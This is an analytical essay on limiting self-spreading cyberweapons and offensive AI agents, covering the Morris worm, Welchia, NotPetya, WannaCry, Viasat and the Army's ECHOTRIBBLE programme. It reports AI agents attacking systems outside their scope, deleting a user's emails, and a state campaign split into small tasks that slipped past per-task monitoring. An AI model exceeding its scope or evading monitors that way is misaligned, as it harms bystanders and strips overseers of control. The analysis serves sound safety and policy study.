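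Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. Hoy and colleagues trace the familiar figure of 6,000 to press accounts, which reportedly applied MIT's 10% infection rate to the whole network of more than 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines and caused losses of $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, so the losses were mainly computing and staff time.

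When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late. Steven Bellovin, quoted in Computerwoche, explained that Morris "didn't do the arithmetic right on the exponential growth".

### Welchia

The Welchia worm appeared in August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm, and entered computers through the same Windows flaw. It then removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw, changes that many owners might have welcomed.

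Welchia's searches and downloads saturated networks. It nearly halted web services for 50,000 PCs on the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet (Route Fifty, *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl*, 2003), and it was still affecting about 5,000 computers there on the morning of 21 August (Nextgov, *Virus worms into NMCI*, 2003). It also overloaded the Department of Veterans Affairs network (Nextgov, *Attack of the worms*, 2003). In September it disrupted the State Department's system for screening visa applicants for a few hours (Naraine, *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, 2003).

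Welchia did the Navy more harm than Blaster, the worm it was meant to remove. The Navy's antivirus software already recognised Blaster, and its staff were still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia installed the patch without asking anyone, so the staff had no chance to finish testing it first.

A target check would not have prevented this, because many of the machines were the kind that Welchia was written to repair. Welchia's expiry date came months too late. A rate limit would probably have helped, since the volume of traffic caused the harm. But to set one, the author would have needed to know how much traffic the Navy's network could handle.

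### NotPetya

NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, copied itself rapidly and carried a destructive payload. It reached its first machines through a compromised software update. It then spread inside organisations by several means, including stolen credentials and tools that administrators use to run programs remotely, as *Bending the Curve* describes. Closing one of these routes would have left the others open.

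The NotPetya attack began in Ukraine. It then spread uncontrolled between corporate networks and hit dozens of unrelated companies, according to The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection With NotPetya Attack*. The White House blamed Russia's military. In a statement reported by CNN (2018), it said the attack was part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine and had caused billions of dollars in damage across Europe, Asia and the Americas.

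The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage from NotPetya was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). But if the total was about $10 billion, the damage outside Ukraine was about $2 billion. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million.

In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month. The charges are allegations, but the harm to Heritage Valley shows that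 distance from Ukraine gave little protection.

### Design error and indifference to bystanders

Morris made a design error. He built in a limit on the worm's spread but set it wrong, and he tried to stop the worm once he saw the result. But he had also weakened the check on purpose, and the owners of the computers bore the risk. Welchia's helpful payload and expiry date suggest that its author also misjudged the traffic it would create, although he or she was willing to alter other people's machines without permission.

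NotPetya's spread looks more like the result of indifference. Its makers gave it several ways to spread and a payload with no target check, nearly thirty years after the Morris worm showed what uncontrolled copying can do. John Demers, then a US assistant attorney general, accused Russia of "wantonly causing unprecedented damage to pursue small tactical advantages". The code does not prove what the makers expected. They may have thought the damage would stay in Ukraine, where most of it occurred according to ESET's figures, and misjudged how closely Ukrainian networks were connected to foreign ones. But makers who cared about bystanders could have guarded against that mistake with a target check.

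The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Better estimates and a test on a few dozen connected machines might have prevented Morris's error. They would do much less to stop makers who know the software may escape and release it anyway.

### Whether to bar self-copying

Antivirus researchers have argued against self-copying code for decades, even when its purpose is good. In 1994, the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev asked members of an online forum why a "beneficial" virus was a bad idea and sorted their answers into twelve objections. Cobb and Lee (2014), in *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason*, recommend the list to any state considering malicious code. Several objections apply directly to weapons: nobody can reliably control the spread, errors are hard to fix after release, and copying wastes other people's resources. After Welchia, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver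 (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, called the reported failure of the Navy's network the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

A ban on autonomous spread might not hinder attackers much at present. Baiardi and Sammartino write that attackers now generally prefer separate intrusions, partly because these are faster when there are few targets. Human attackers used separate intrusions in 2019 to plant the LockerGoga malware at the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro. But Baiardi and Sammartino expect autonomous spread to become a viable choice in future, so a ban could hinder states more later.

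The military case for self-copying is strongest when the target is on a network with no outside connection. Operators cannot break in remotely, so the software has to cross on something that people carry in, such as a USB drive or a contractor's laptop. Operators may not know which device will reach the network, and copying lets them try many. Suppose each device has a 5% chance of being connected to the target network. One infected device would probably fail, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 gets through is about 92%. Most of the 50 would be bystander systems.

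The exception for disconnected networks would allow self-copying where the operator has the least control over it. Recall is hardest there because an operator who cannot reach the network to deliver the software will also struggle to send it a stop command. Baiardi and Sammartino note that some weapons for such targets have no means of contact with the operator. The software can also leave the network by the same route it entered, as Stuxnet did on contractors' laptops.

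Attackers can sometimes reach a disconnected network without using software that copies itself. Raymond and colleagues list access through an insider and through a USB drive left in a car park, and Baiardi and Sammartino describe simple weapons that a person delivers by USB drive and that run at once. The insider or the person delivering the drive may be caught, and a stranger may pick up a drive left in a car park. But if someone makes a mistake, software that cannot copy itself is much less likely to spread beyond the first machine.

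A ban on self-copying would have prevented the harm from the Morris worm and Welchia, which came from the copying itself. It would have prevented only part of the harm from NotPetya, because the compromised update would still have carried the payload to many machines. Cobb and Lee concede that leaving out self-copying solves only some of the problems and limits what the weapon can do. They add that other people may still copy the code, either by accident when cloning or archiving an infected system, or on purpose to reuse it.

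The best rule is probably to bar self-copying by default and allow it only when the target is disconnected and there is no other way to reach it. Because planners can rarely be sure of *p*, they should have to justify the maximum number of infections, not the average. To calculate that maximum, they would need to cap both copies and generations across all routes, then multiply the limit for each release by the number of initial releases. Ten releases with a maximum of 13 machines each could infect 130. Few operations may qualify, because planners who know the path to the target well enough to set such a low cap may also know enough to have someone deliver the software by hand.

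## Stopping the software and reversing its effects

Caps on copying limit how many machines the software reaches, but each copy keeps running until something stops it. Makers can build in an expiry date, a stop signal, or a permission that must be renewed. In the last case, the operators allow the software to act for a short period, and any copy that doesn't receive a renewal in time halts.

Stopping the software does not undo what it has already done, such as wiping a disk, so its makers also need to limit the effects it can have.

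### Expiry dates, stop signals and renewable permissions

An expiry date needs no contact with the operators, so it works even on a disconnected network. Raymond and colleagues list several early examples, including Code Red II, which had an end date of 1 October 2001, and MyDoom, which stopped spreading on 12 February 2004. But nobody can bring the date forward. If the operators of a weapon set to expire after 30 days learn on day 3 that it is attacking the wrong machines, the attacks will continue for another 27 days. Stuxnet's last expiry date came too late to limit its spread.

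The stop date also depends on the infected computer's clock, which the attacker does not control. If that clock is a year behind, the software runs for a year too long. If it is ahead, the software stops early, and a defender who has found the date in the code can set clocks forward to stop it. The software could instead count the days since it arrived, but then every new copy would start its own count, and the outbreak could last much longer than any single copy.

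A stop signal lets operators act as soon as they notice a mistake, but only on the copies they can reach. Some signals work without a network. The 2001 worm Code Red did not infect machines that had a file named "notworm", so owners who knew this could protect their machine by creating the file.

A renewable permission gives the operators the same chance to react, and it also stops the copies they cannot reach. Raymond and colleagues report no such permission in the 18 programs they surveyed, so the argument for it is based more on reasoning than on experience.

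| Problem | Expiry date | Stop signal | Renewable permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact fails | Halts on the date anyway | Keeps running | Halts when the current period ends |
| Clock is behind | Runs past the date | Little effect | Runs past the end of the period |
| Clock is ahead | Halts early | Little effect | Halts early |
| Defender finds the mechanism | Can set clocks forward | Can send the signal | Can block renewals |
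| Someone forges a message | No message to forge | Halts | Keeps running |

A forged renewal could keep the weapon running after its operators wanted it to end, so renewals need a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. They also need a date or serial number, so that the weapon can reject an old renewal that someone has recorded and sent again. A forged stop signal would only halt the weapon, and requiring a signature on stop signals has the drawback that nobody except the operators can then stop it. Operators will usually want that restriction, since the enemy could use an unsigned stop signal as a defence, but bystanders would be better off if anyone could stop the weapon.

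### Failing in opposite directions

A weapon that loses contact with its operators keeps running if it is designed to run until it receives a stop signal, but halts if it needs renewed permission to continue. If 1,000 of a weapon's 10,000 copies have lost contact when the operators discover a mistake, a stop signal halts the other 9,000 but leaves those 1,000 running indefinitely. If permission instead expires after a day, the operators can stop renewing it, and all 10,000 halt within a day. But the 1,000 copies that lost contact also halt when there was no mistake, even though they may have been on the right machines.

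On a poor connection the loss can be much larger. If each daily renewal has a 95% chance of arriving, and failures are independent, a copy has only a 21% chance of receiving 30 in a row. If each permission instead lasts three days and the software still tries to renew it daily, only three failures in a row will halt a copy, and its chance of lasting 30 days rises to about 99.7%. The true chance is lower because real outages often last for days, so failures are not independent. But with the longer permission, a copy may run for up to three days after the operators decide to stop it.

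Owners who suspect an attack often disconnect their network. A weapon that relies on a stop signal then keeps running because the signal can't reach it, while one that relies on a renewable permission halts when the permission expires. Halting protects bystanders, but a commander may reject a weapon that the enemy can defeat by disconnecting the network.

Software on a network with no outside connection cannot receive renewals, so its makers have to rely on an expiry date or on a condition the software can detect on the machine. Where contact is possible, the safest design is probably a renewable permission with a fixed expiry date, because the date still ends the operation if someone steals the key that signs the renewals.

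### WannaCry

WannaCry, the worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom in May 2017, had a stop signal its makers may not have intended. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), the researcher Marcus Hutchins describes running a sample and seeing it contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track the infections, as he had done with several thousand other addresses over the previous year.

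WannaCry tried to reach this address before it encrypted anything. It exited if the connection succeeded and otherwise went ahead with the attack. Hutchins had therefore unknowingly stopped new infections by that version when he registered the address. One of his employees read the code and wrongly told him that registering the address had triggered the encryption. Hutchins checked by running the sample twice. It did nothing when the address was reachable and encrypted his test machine when the address was blocked. Defenders who find an unexplained signal in a weapon have to run the same kind of test before they use the signal.

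Hutchins came to think that the address, which many people called a kill switch, was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some of the isolated environments in which researchers run malware answer every web request, even for addresses that do not exist. A reply from an unregistered address would therefore be a sign that the program was being studied and should exit. The Necurs trojan used a similar check with five random addresses. WannaCry used a single fixed address, so registering it made every infected computer look like one of these isolated environments.

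This explanation fits the code well, though it does not prove what the makers intended. They could have registered the address themselves to stop the worm if they lost control of it. But they left the address for anyone to register and did not use it during at least five hours of rapid spread, which would be odd if they had meant it as an off switch.

Hutchins told TechCentral that 5,000 to 6,000 systems were connecting to the address when he registered it, and that the number reached 200,000 within an hour. According to the security company Kryptos, the address has since blocked about 100 million attempted infections. This protection lasts only as long as someone keeps the address working. A machine that cannot reach the address, for example because its network blocks outside connections, is not protected.

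The signal also came too late for many victims. WannaCry shut down more than 75,000 computers in 99 countries within 24 hours, including some at British hospitals, according to TechYes' *Registering a single web address may have stopped a global malware attack*. Registering the address did not decrypt victims' files or repair the Windows flaw, and Hutchins warned that the attackers could remove the check and try again.

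New versions appeared within two days. *WannaCry new variants detected* (2017) describes two from 14 May. One used a different address, which its discoverers quickly registered, and the other spread but could not encrypt files because of a corrupted archive. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that on 15 May the company registered the address in another version and saw about one connection a second.

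### Flame's self-removal

The operators of Flame used a stop signal deliberately, though mainly to protect themselves. Around the start of June 2012, soon after researchers exposed the spying tool, they ordered infected computers to download a removal module. It deleted Flame's files and overwrote them with random characters, according to The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012). Symantec caught the command on decoy machines it had infected on purpose. The owner of an ordinary computer would not have noticed the removal.

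Flame had a built-in removal feature, named SUICIDE. IT World Canada reports that nobody outside the operation knew why the operators sent a separate removal module instead. The latest version of that module dated from 9 May, about three weeks before they used it, so they had apparently prepared for Flame to be discovered.

The command reached only the computers that contacted servers still under the operators' control. ITPro's *Complex Flame malware 'faked its own death'* notes that researchers had seized some of the others. Seizing a weapon's servers normally helps its victims by cutting the operators off from infected machines, but it also blocks any recall that depends on those servers.

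Flame's makers reworked it, and the new version was probably in use between 2014 and 2016, according to CyberScoop's *Nation-state hacking kit ‘Flame’ had a second life, researchers say*. Many researchers had thought the removal was the end of Flame. A recall removes some copies of a weapon, but its makers still have the code.

### Secrecy against recall

Each message between a weapon and its operators gives a defender something to detect. If 10,000 copies request a renewal every day, they send 300,000 requests in a month, and investigators may be able to trace the operators through the server that answers them. A stop signal creates similar traffic if each copy has to keep checking for it. Hutchins noticed WannaCry's web request as soon as he ran the sample, and he used the same traffic to map infections around the world.

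This visibility helps bystanders find and remove the software. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to prefer an expiry date, which creates no traffic but leaves the attacker unable to correct a mistake. The longer the operation has to stay secret, the more time such a mistake has to do harm.

Raymond and colleagues suggest payloads that delete themselves from memory so that others cannot learn which flaw the weapon exploited or who made it. If the weapon hits the wrong machine, however, deletion may also destroy the evidence needed to determine whether the target check failed, the planners supplied a bad description, or the software changed something its makers had overlooked. The owner of the damaged machine would then have no reliable way to tell what else the software affected.

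The software could send its operators a record before it deletes itself, but this would create more traffic. It could also leave a signed record on the machine, which would help the owner but might identify the attacker. A state that plans to deny the operation will probably choose neither option.

### Temporary and reversible effects

The effects of some attacks end on their own. A denial-of-service attack floods a website with traffic, and the site usually works again soon after the flood stops. Other attacks leave changes that someone has to undo. In *Towards Reversible Cyberattacks*, Neil Rowe (2010) asks how the attacker could undo these changes faster and better than the victim could by restoring backups.

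Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes four methods of reversible attack. The attacker can encrypt data or programs and later decrypt them, or rearrange them according to a recorded plan and later put them back. The attacker can also withhold messages and deliver them afterwards, or show false error messages and later reveal that nothing was broken. Even these methods can have lasting effects, since a message may be useless by the time it arrives, and people who have seen false errors may distrust their computers for a long time.

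Rowe's attacker needs an effect that the victim cannot easily repair, so that the pressure continues. The victim then depends on the attacker to reverse it, which is a serious problem if the victim is a bystander. A hospital whose files a weapon has encrypted by mistake must wait for operators who may have lost contact with the machine or may not want to admit the attack. A disruption that ends by itself is safer for bystanders than one that lasts until the attacker ends it.

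Rowe recognises that an effect can become harder to undo over time. Victims may close their internet connections, so the attacker can no longer reach the machines. They may also load the wrong backups, leaving a mixture of old and new software that neither side can repair. And the attackers may be slow to stop. Rowe thinks that if Georgia had surrendered midway through its 2008 war with Russia, the cyberattacks would have continued for quite a while, because the attackers had coordinated them mostly in advance.

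One of Rowe's remedies is to give the decryption key to a neutral party such as the United Nations, which could repair both sides' systems in stages so that neither gained an advantage. This would help if the attacker refused to cooperate, but not if the victim's machines were out of reach. It would also require the attacker to admit the operation, at least to the neutral party.

Reversible weapons might also make attacks more common. If an attacker can reverse collateral damage, "there are more options for usage", the researcher Max Smeets said in C4ISRNET's *Why reversible cyberattacks could become standard in digital warfare* (2018). Rowe acknowledges that reversibility gives states less reason not to attack, but expects the risk of sanctions and counterattacks to keep deterring them. A planner who overestimates how much of the damage can be reversed will approve attacks that cause lasting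 harm.

### Barred actions

Barring certain actions in advance avoids the need to repair their effects later. For example, developers can leave out any ability to delete data or change the settings of physical equipment. This is safer than including the ability with a rule against using it, because the rule could fail.

The list has to cover actions that look harmless. According to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026), attackers changed refrigerator settings at about 700 French shops in October 2026, causing extensive food losses and at least 15 fires. Iran called the French accusation "baseless and biased" (ABC News, *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France*, 2026). A temperature setting is easy to change back, but doing so does not restore spoiled food or repair fire damage.

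*Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that freezers in several European countries went to 50°C in a further wave of attacks on 2 November, and that a Swedish supermarket manager found that staff could not adjust them. Neither wave is known to have involved an autonomous weapon, but both show why a ban on deleting or encrypting data would not be enough for software that can reach physical equipment.

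### A hospital system down for six hours

An attack that locks a hospital's computer system and releases it six hours later with every file intact is fully reversible by the usual technical measure. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* separates direct effects on the attacked computer or network from indirect effects on the devices it controls and the people who rely on it. Direct effects are often quick to reverse, but indirect effects are almost always more important.

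For each indirect effect, planners need to compare the length of the outage with the time the patient or service can wait. A routine appointment can wait for days, but an emergency patient who needs a scan may not be able to wait six hours. Rowe points out that a patient on a computer-controlled respirator can die if the computer delays its actions. The harm to some patients will be permanent even if the attacker restores all the computers.

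*Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (James, 2026) reports that in November 2026 attackers changed the temperature setting of units storing frozen plasma for France's blood service from about −30°C to 110°C. A technician noticed the rising temperature overnight, and the French Health Ministry said the attack had no operational consequences. If nobody had noticed until the plasma spoiled, resetting the temperature would not have saved it.

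Faster repair may shorten the outage very little. Even if decrypting a hospital's files takes ten minutes, the operators first have to learn that they have hit a hospital, decide to reverse the attack and regain contact with its machines. Hospital staff then have to check that the restored system is safe to use.

The delays also continue after the system returns. Suppose a hospital receives and normally treats 20 patients an hour, but can treat only 10 an hour using paper records. After six hours, it has a backlog of 60. If it can then treat 24 an hour while 20 keep arriving, clearing the backlog takes another 15 hours. Some of those patients will have gone to other hospitals, adding to the load there. Planners should therefore bar such an outage rather than rely on being able to end it.

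### Viasat and the wind turbines

The attack on the satellite company Viasat, on the morning Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, shows how far indirect effects can spread. American and European officials believe its purpose was to disrupt the Ukrainian government's and military's communications, according to The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions*. The attackers entered the network that managed Viasat's KA-SAT service and sent commands to many modems at once. People directed this attack, but an autonomous weapon that disabled the same modems would have had the same consequences.

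Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* explains that the commands were legitimate management commands, but that they overwrote key data in the modems' memory. Tens of thousands of modems, many of them outside Ukraine, lost their connection. A list that barred only malicious code would have allowed these commands. To prevent the damage, the list would have had to bar any action that left a modem unable to connect.

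Viasat found no damage to the modems' electronics and said that a factory reset could fully restore them. Yet the company shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because new modems were often the quickest way to get customers back online. The attack had cut the connection that a remote repair would normally use. Rowe expects attackers to reverse their effects remotely, which is very difficult when the effect is a lost connection.

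Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out control of Enercon wind turbines* (2022) reports that the attack cut off remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines, made by the German company Enercon, had a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. They kept producing electricity in automatic mode. Grid operators could still limit their output through a separate connection, according to Enercon's statement in EVWind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*. But Enercon could no longer detect faults remotely and had to ask owners to report them.

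Repairs took weeks. Enercon had reconnected 677 wind farms by 22 March, 26 days after the attack, but 618 were still cut off, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. EVWind reports that more than 95% of the affected turbines were back online by 19 April. Technicians had to replace hardware at the turbines or connect the wind farms through mobile networks. Many farms had no backup link.

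The harm could have been worse if the turbines had needed the satellite link to run safely. The power supply was protected because the turbines could run without the link and the grid operators had a separate connection, neither of which the attackers controlled. To predict the outcome, planners would have needed to know that the satellite network served wind farms, what the turbines used the link for and whether they had another connection. Viasat sold the service through distributors and did not usually deal directly with the people who used its modems, so an attacker who copied its customer list might have found the distributors but not the turbines.

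## Setting limits for AI agents that choose their own methods

Planners can rule out a particular outage if they know every action the software can take. An AI agent chooses its actions after release, so planners can set its goal, its tools and the networks it may use, but not its sequence of steps.

At each step, the agent's AI model receives the goal and the record of events so far, then outputs an action, such as opening a file or connecting to another machine. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the record for the next step. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 100 billion billion possible sequences, too many for anyone to review.

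Designers can instead set limits that hold for every sequence of actions. For example, an agent cannot delete files through a harness that has no means of deleting them. But limits on single actions do not rule out every harmful combination. An agent allowed to read an address book and send email can write to everyone in the book, even if nobody meant to allow that.

Attackers already let AI agents choose their own methods. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes a campaign in which hackers working for a state set the objectives and rough constraints, and a system built on Anthropic's Claude Code handled the rest, from reconnaissance to data collection.

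### The layers of limits

The first layer is training. Developers can train a model to avoid destructive commands or to stop when its confidence is low. This makes unwanted actions less likely, but nothing outside the model prevents them, so training is closer to an instructed limit than to an enforced one. Developers also can't train a weapon to refuse all attacks, as they might with a commercial chatbot. They have to train it to distinguish permitted targets from prohibited ones, which can depend on information the weapon doesn't have.

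The written goal and scope are also instructed limits. The agent may misread or lose them, as the agent that deleted a user's emails did. In 2026, some models attacked systems outside their scope during tests. Operators can also enforce part of the scope by having the harness block every address that isn't on a permitted list. This makes that part of the scope much harder for the agent to break, although the limit is only as accurate as the list.

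Tools and credentials are enforced limits, because the agent starts with only what its operators grant. These limits work best when each tool does one narrow thing. An agent with a general command line can do almost anything its account permits, so leaving out a "delete" tool achieves little if the account can delete files.

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a report on a NATO workshop, suggests a stricter separation for systems that can kill, in which the agent controls only the non-lethal part and physically cannot reach the lethal part. It also suggests running three versions of an agent and following the majority. If each version is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three agents built on the same model are likely to share errors, which could make the improvement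 small.

Network boundaries are also enforced. A firewall can block every connection except those to permitted systems, and it works even if the agent misunderstands its scope. But it cannot protect a bystander system on the same permitted network as the target.

Human approval is an enforced limit if the harness holds an action until someone answers. If the operators only tell the agent to ask first, the limit is instructed, and the agent could act without asking.

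Monitoring can enforce limits if a separate system can halt the agent, but the monitor has to detect the problem in time. If halting takes five seconds, an agent that takes two actions a second will take ten more before it stops. Harm may also be hard to see in any single action. According to Irregular, the state campaign looked to Anthropic like thousands of small, plausible security tasks. A monitor that assessed each task separately might have allowed them all.

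The US Army wants several of these enforced limits for agents that defend its own network. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes a pilot programme called Project Griffin, whose agents would act through existing security tools. Their commands would fall into seven groups, from temporary firewall blocks to vulnerability repairs. Administrators could set how confident the system must be before it takes each level of response. They could also undo commands and, at the higher levels, stop pending actions within seconds. The system would log every action.

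These requirements, which the Army has put to companies, show what it considers necessary but not how well the limits work. The confidence settings, for instance, depend on accurate estimates. The system could be 95% confident in a group of responses when only 80% of them are right.

### Why enforced limits weaken on an adversary's network

Project Griffin's limits rely on the Army controlling the machines, the security tools and the connections between them. An attacker controls few of these on the target's network.

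How much control the operators keep depends on where the agent runs. If the model and harness stay on the operators' servers and send commands to the target, the operators can still check and approve each command or halt the agent. If the connection breaks, no new commands reach the target, but those already sent may keep running.

If the whole agent runs on the target's machine, its harness does too. The harness can still check actions against a list, but it is now part of the weapon, like a worm's target check. Whoever controls the machine may be able to change the harness, and so might an agent with full rights over the machine. Approval and halt commands have to cross a connection that the operators don't control.

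| Layer | Type | On the operators' own network | When the agent runs on an adversary's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Instructed | Makes harmful choices less likely | False information can mislead the agent |
| Written goal and scope | Instructed | The agent may misread or lose them | Planted text may also contradict them |
| Tools and credentials | Enforced | The agent has what operators grant | The agent may find more on the target |
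| Network boundaries | Enforced | The operators' firewall blocks other networks | Only the adversary's boundaries remain |
| Human approval | Enforced if the harness waits for an answer | Works if reviewers can keep up | Needs a connection |
| Monitoring and halting | Enforced if a separate system does it | Can stop the agent quickly | Needs a connection and honest reports |

An agent on a disconnected target cannot use a model on a distant server, so it has to carry a model with it or find one on the target's network. Kott and colleagues expected computing power to limit agents on mobile equipment, and a weapon faces a similar problem on a small device. A model small enough to run there will probably be worse at recognising a hospital than a model in a data centre would be.

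The adversary also controls what the agent sees, and can plant text that lures it towards decoys and dead ends. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that such text cut attack success by up to 91% in tests and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. But false text that can steer an agent towards a decoy might also steer it towards a bystander. An enforced list of addresses would resist such deception better than a written instruction, because the list does not depend on the agent's judgment.

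Some limits still work on the adversary's machine. A payload encrypted like the one in Gauss stays locked because neither the agent nor the adversary has the key. But a capable agent may not need the payload. The Viasat attackers disabled modems with legitimate management commands, and an agent could similarly use tools already on the target to do something its makers left out of its toolkit.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

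US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its adversaries, is seeking an agent that would work under these conditions, in a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The Intercept's *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026) described the programme in October, based on documents the command had circulated to potential contractors.

Human soldiers have done most of the command's hacking so far, and the command wants to hand some attacks to AI. The documents describe agents that move through computer networks by themselves, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". A question-and-answer document calls the programme "primarily focused" on offensive missions. It says neutralizing could mean disabling a threat completely or temporarily, or deleting it from the target. Some of these effects are much harder to reverse than others, so an order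 to "neutralize" would leave an important decision to the agent unless its operators specified which effect they wanted.

Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) summarises the rest of The Intercept's findings. The software would move from device to device, like a worm, and could reach both cloud systems and disconnected ones. It would report to the Army as little as possible and hide any necessary transmissions. When it finished, it would destroy itself, ideally before the target noticed.

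The Army could give the agents "predefined triggers" that dictate what and where to attack. The documents also call for "Self-Directed Behavior". It is unclear how tightly the triggers would bind the agents. If ordinary code tests for a trigger, the trigger works much like the target checks in older weapons. If the model interprets the trigger, it is a limit the model has been instructed to follow. Either way, a trigger that specifies only the target leaves the agent to choose how to reach it.

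Much of the programme is public. Its official name is the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool, according to *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026). The command's technology centre runs it with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia. On its page, the nonprofit says that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight" and asks for stealthy, lightweight software.

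*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reconstructs the selection from public records. On 24 June, 43 people from 29 organisations, including Amazon Web Services and Dakota State University, attended an event in Augusta. Companies then submitted 65 white papers in response to a public notice of 16 July. Five companies presented ideas at a virtual event from 6 to 8 October. The organisers chose one on the last day but did not name it, and said a statement of work and a contract would follow.

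Slides from the June event showed a prototype due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. If the chosen company still needs six months after an October selection, it cannot deliver before April 2027. No prototype was publicly known in early December 2026.

The slides also give an example in which the software starts on a laptop, looks for other devices on its network and builds separate versions for a tablet, a Mac and a Windows PC. Each copy would need the same limits as the original. A worm's copies normally carry the same code, but an agent that adapts itself to each device could omit or alter a limit. A cap on the total number of copies would also be hard to enforce if the copies could not contact one another or the Army.

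The published plan has little room for human approval or monitoring compared with Project Griffin, because the agents would seldom report back. The Army also would not control the boundaries on the adversary's network, so it would have to depend mainly on training, the triggers and whatever it had left out of the software.

### The path to the target

In a comment to The Intercept that Bot Mutiny quotes, Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security company Abundant, accepted that such an agent might hit its target, but asked "what path will it take?" He imagined an adversary running its operations from inside a US water utility's network, and an agent that takes down the utility to reach the adversary. He also worried about small businesses, law firms and infrastructure operators that have no security staff.

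Even a perfect target check would not prevent this, because the agent may change settings or interrupt services on any machine it passes through. The makers of a worm decide beforehand how it will enter each machine, so they can test the effects of that method. An agent may enter one machine harmlessly and then disrupt the next by using a method nobody has tested. To protect the water utility, the agent's limits would have to cover every action it takes along the route.

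William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that current public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. If the harness, the system around a powerful machine, is badly built, he said, the machine may well pursue its goal in a way its operators did not intend. Designers can improve the harness even if the model's judgement remains poor.

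David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, went further and said that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralize threats is "incredibly dangerous". Krueger founded an organisation that wants a moratorium on AI development, so he opposes much more than this programme. But he also cited cases in which AI systems knowingly attacked unintended targets, which do not depend on his wider position.

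The Intercept asked Army Cyber Command how it would prevent inadvertent damage, but the command did not respond, so it is unclear whether it has planned safeguards. The programme is young, and the statement of work would be a natural place to require them. Pearl (2026), in *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries*, also finds it unclear whether the programme has produced any hacking tools yet.

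### What the command says about risk

Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described a more cautious practice at a conference in August 2026. His staff meet every day to set limits for agents and decide which risks need a human answer, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. He said that "right now, today, humans are all responsible for risk."

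The command was already using agents widely. Some played the attacker in security exercises, and 17 agent-based units searched the Defense Department's network every day. Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, builds both the agents and their harnesses, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. By October it had "mapped out" an entire network defence team of agents, according to Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

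Eubank told DefenseScoop that the command avoids the large companies' most advanced models, partly because of cost. When an agent makes a mistake, the team teaches it the right way and it retrains. Retraining may correct the mistake, but it also changes the agent, so its earlier record is a less reliable guide to what it will do next.

In October, Eubank said that all work was still "human-in-the-loop" but agents might do some of it alone in the future. Ceder (2026) explains in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that people watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board inside the command then decides whether each agent may continue unsupervised. Every team of agents checks in with its human team daily.

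A daily check-in is much looser supervision than approving each action. Eubank also said that an agent can do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, the agent does about three months of an officer's work between check-ins. A supervisor could examine the results and a sample of the steps, but not every step.

Eubank's statements are consistent with ECHOTRIBBLE because they describe current practice, and the tool may not exist yet. They could remain true after its release in the sense that the commander who released it would be responsible for the damage, but that responsibility would not give anyone a chance to stop a particular action. The command has also moved faster than it planned in an earlier roadmap, which put semi-autonomous agents as late as 2033, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*.

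### The argument for autonomy at machine speed

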